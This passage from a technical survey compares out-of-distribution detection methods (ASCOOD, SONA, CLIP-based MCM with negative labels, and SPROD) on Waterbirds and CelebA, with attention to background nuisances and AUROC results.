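Large gradients mark the parts of an image that the classifier uses, which could be the lake if the classifier relies on the background. The synthetic outlier would then keep the bird but lose the water, and training on it would make the network less confident when it classifies birds.

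The supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares other ways of making outliers, which gives a partial check. The table shows AUROC in per cent for shared-nuisance inputs.

| How the outliers are made | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Add the largest gradients | 97.5 | 84.1 |
| Shuffle the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients | 97.4 | 85.4 |
| Shuffle a random 5% of pixels | 96.5 | 84.8 |
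| Shuffle all pixels | 89.3 | 81.7 |
| Add random noise everywhere, best setting | 91.7 | 86.5 |

On Waterbirds, choosing which pixels to shuffle by their gradients beats choosing them at random by 0.9 points when 5% are shuffled and by 2.3 points when 20% are. The gradients therefore seem to help locate part of the bird. Shuffling every pixel, which also destroys the lake, lowers performance by about 8 points.

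Outliers made by shuffling a random 5% of the picture work almost as well as those designed to destroy the bird, even though the bird should still be easy to see. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing the object. On CelebA, random noise over the whole picture works best, so the 86.5% in the main results doesn't depend on finding the hair.

Gradient addition has a clearer advantage when the unfamiliar inputs contain real objects. With 46 unfamiliar models of car, it scored 91.9%, compared with 86.3% for gradient subtraction, 85.4% for shuffling and 87.1% for ordinary training with MSP. With ten unfamiliar types of aircraft, the scores were 89.8%, 83.6%, 83.9% and 80.5%, in the same order. These tests usefully supplement Waterbirds, where the unfamiliar scenes look much like pictures with the bird erased. A network trained on such outliers might detect a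 boat less easily than an empty lake.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Fixing α at 10 lowered the Waterbirds score to 90.6%. Raising one of the two constants in the training objective from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the score to 80.3%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Developers who have no unfamiliar pictures for validation could easily choose poor settings.

### Replacing the object with an image generator

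*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, a method that replaces the object instead of damaging it. SONA uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the model can predict the noise with or without a text prompt c. The difference between the two predictions, ψ(c), shows where the prompt affects the picture.

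To turn a barn into an outlier, SONA works as follows:

1. Add noise to the picture, stopping at a random point between 1 and 50 steps.
2. At each step back, compute ψ for the old class name, "barn", and for a new one, such as "airliner".
3. Mark the places where ψ(old) is largest as the object, M_S(old), and those where it is smallest as the nuisance, M_N(old). Mark M_S(new) in the same way.
4. Shift the noise prediction by a multiple of

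Δ = −M_S(old) ψ(old) + M_N(old) ψ(old) + M_S(new) [1 − M_N(old)] ψ(new)

The first term removes the barn, the second preserves its surroundings, and the third adds the airliner without covering those surroundings. Starting from a noisier image changes more of the surroundings, so outliers generated from different noise levels keep different amounts of the nuisance.

The classifier then trains on the original pictures and the outliers, with equal class probabilities as the target for each outlier. A penalty also reduces the mutual information between the representations of a picture and its outlier. Since the picture and its outlier mainly share the nuisance, the penalty discourages features that describe the nuisance, much as NuRD's penalty does. However, a network could also satisfy the penalty by giving every outlier the same representation, while still encoding the background of familiar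 pictures.

Yoon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and used the energy score to detect unfamiliar images. On unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones, SONA had an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training, 84.8% for outlier exposure with real photographs, and 80.6% for DreamOOD, which generates outliers from random noise instead of from training pictures. On images less similar to the known classes, SONA scored 95.9% and ordinary training 90.9%.

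Their ablation directly tests whether outliers should keep the nuisance. The scores are for the unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones.

| Changes made by the generator | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| The same guidance over the whole picture | 82.9 |
| Remove the old object | 83.7 |
| Also add a new object, wherever the generator places it | 82.6 |
| Also add a new object, but not over the nuisance | 84.6 |
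| The same, and actively preserve the nuisance | 88.4 |

Preserving the nuisance adds 3.8 points, more than any other change. The mutual-information penalty matters less: without it, the full method still scores 87.2%.

SONA's gains are smaller when the known and unknown classes are all birds. On three splits of NABirds, which covers North American species, it scored 77% to 79% on unfamiliar species, 2.5 to 3.7 points above MSP. When the familiar test pictures also included corrupted photographs and drawings of the 200 ImageNet classes, SONA's score on similar unfamiliar classes dropped to 58.2%, against 54.4% for MSP. SONA therefore does little to help a detector accept familiar objects that look different from the training pictures.

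These benchmarks don't control how strongly the background correlates with the label, so they can't show how well SONA would perform at ρ = 0.9. The generator may also have learned spurious correlations. If the word "duck" affects the pond as well as the bird, SONA could mark the pond as part of the object and remove it.

### Comparing a picture with class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) explains that this lets the models recognise classes without training on the task. Developers can therefore build a "zero-shot" detector from a list of class names.

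The pioneering method is maximum concept matching (MCM). As *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, MCM writes a prompt for each known class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and measures how similar the picture is to each prompt. With s_k as the similarity for class k and τ as a temperature, the score is

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

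This score has the same form as MSP, so with two classes it depends only on the gap between the similarities. Suppose a picture of a duck on a lake has s/τ values of 6 for "waterbird" and 3 for "landbird", and a picture of an empty lake has 4 and 1. The gap is 3 in both cases, so both pictures score 0.95, even though the empty lake matches both labels less well.

Negative labels can fix this. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, which adds words from a dictionary such as WordNet and asks how much of the total probability goes to the known classes:

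S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_k/τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_k/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j/τ)]

If "lake" is a negative label with a value of 4 for the duck picture and 7 for the picture of the empty lake, their scores become 0.89 and 0.05.

But a detector may not have "lake" on its list. According to *NegRefine* (2025), the standard procedure picks the words least similar to the known class names. This could exclude the names of familiar backgrounds, such as "lake", which may be too similar to "waterbird". *NegRefine* addresses the opposite mistake, where a negative label is a more specific name for a known class. CLIP tends to give higher scores to specific names, so "mallard" could outscore "waterbird" and cause the detector to flag an ordinary duck as unfamiliar.

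Other detectors adapt CLIP with a few pictures of each known class, and some of them use the backgrounds as outliers. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) learns a prompt for background information that the classes share. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) describes a rule that treats an image patch as background if the true class is not among the k classes most similar to it. Training then makes the background patches equally similar to every class. This rule could fail on backgrounds that are correlated with the label. If CLIP associates water with waterbirds, for example, the rule counts a patch of lake as part of the bird. According to the paper, patches that resemble other classes can mislead training, and backgrounds that often accompany a class can mislead predictions.

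### Familiar backgrounds in vision-language models

A zero-shot detector isn't trained on the Waterbirds training set, so its scores don't depend on ρ. It may still have learned from its pretraining data that some objects and backgrounds often appear together.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) measured this on videos that combine a person performing one action with the background of another. Given a single frame and 400 possible actions, CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background's action in 15.1%. SigLIP2 gave similar results. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89% of the predictions were "presenting weather forecast". The bias was strongest for distinctive backgrounds that nearly always accompany one action. A single frame also gives little information about movement, which makes the background more useful for identifying the action.

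*From What to How* (2025) ran a test closer to detection, checking whether CLIP's similarity to a class name separates real pictures of the class from distractors that contain only a misleading clue. CLIP was more robust to these distractors than ordinary linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. CLIP did much worse when the class name was ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and when the picture contained written words. Anyone building a detector from class names should check for both problems.

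Chat models that accept images also have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) found that every open model it examined showed significant gaps on Waterbirds between pictures with and without the usual background clue.

CLIP often mislabelled Waterbirds images in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, but detection can succeed even when the labels are wrong. If CLIP confidently gives a bird the wrong bird label, a detector still classifies the image as familiar. Published AUROCs for MCM, a detector built on CLIP, range from 90.3% to 98.4% on scenes without birds.

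### Comparison with nuisance-aware training

Puli and colleagues' example with two signs showed that images and labels alone are not enough to identify the nuisance. Zhang and Ranganath get the extra information from a record or an image border. ASCOOD instead relies on the assumption that large gradients mark the object, SONA on what the generator associates with a class name, and MCM on what CLIP learned from captions.

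The table compares the methods, with AUROC in per cent for Waterbirds scenes without birds. The figures for MCM, SPROD and the Mahalanobis score come from *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which collected published results for the existing methods.

| Method | Needs besides images and labels | Main extra cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, energy score | The nuisance or a proxy | A weight model, if the nuisance is complex | 86.9 at ρ = 0.7 |
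| Weights and penalty, Mahalanobis score | The nuisance or a proxy | Retraining the critic between classifier steps | Below 90 |
| ASCOOD, MSP | A pretrained network | Gradients and a second set of images at each step | 90.8 |
| ASCOOD, ODIN | The same, and unfamiliar pictures for tuning | The same, and a gradient for each new picture | 97.5 |
| SONA | Class names and an image generator | Generating the outliers | – |
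| MCM | Class names and CLIP, but no training images | Running CLIP | 90.3 to 98.4 |
| SPROD | A pretrained network | One pass over the training images | 98.3 with ResNet-18, 99.0 with CLIP |

An ASCOOD training step should take two to three times as long as an ordinary one, much less than training with a critic. SONA took about 8 hours on eight GPUs to generate 200,000 images. Training the classifier then took about 5 hours instead of 4, and the finished detector doesn't need the generator. SPROD needs the least compute of the methods that use training images. With CLIP features, it performed nearly as well using a few pictures from each rare group as it did using the full dataset.

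The Waterbirds tests all use scenes without birds, but they differ in the version of the dataset, the network and sometimes the correlation. MCM involves no training on Waterbirds, yet its published scores span 8 points, so the test pictures, prompts or other settings must account for the difference. The "below 90" for the Mahalanobis score is a reading from Zhang and Ranganath's plots. Neither Regmi nor the SPROD paper reran nuisance-aware training, so these figures don't show how far ahead of it the newer methods are. The 0.8-point difference between ASCOOD and SPROD on a ResNet-18 is too small to rank them.

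ASCOOD's CelebA score can be compared with those of Ming and colleagues, who used the same hair colours and a similar correlation. Their energy score on an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 82.0%, close to Regmi's 82.5%. ASCOOD's 86.5% is therefore probably a real but modest improvement on the 83.4% that Ming and colleagues got with group DRO. The CelebA scores of SPROD and of Zhang and Ranganath aren't comparable with ASCOOD's, because both used blond hair as the label.

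The type of image may matter more than these scores when choosing a detector. CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on many pictures of birds and lakes, but may have had few examples of a factory's defective parts or the signs of a rare disease. In those settings, class names are of little help in telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but there is often already a record of which camera or scanner took each image.
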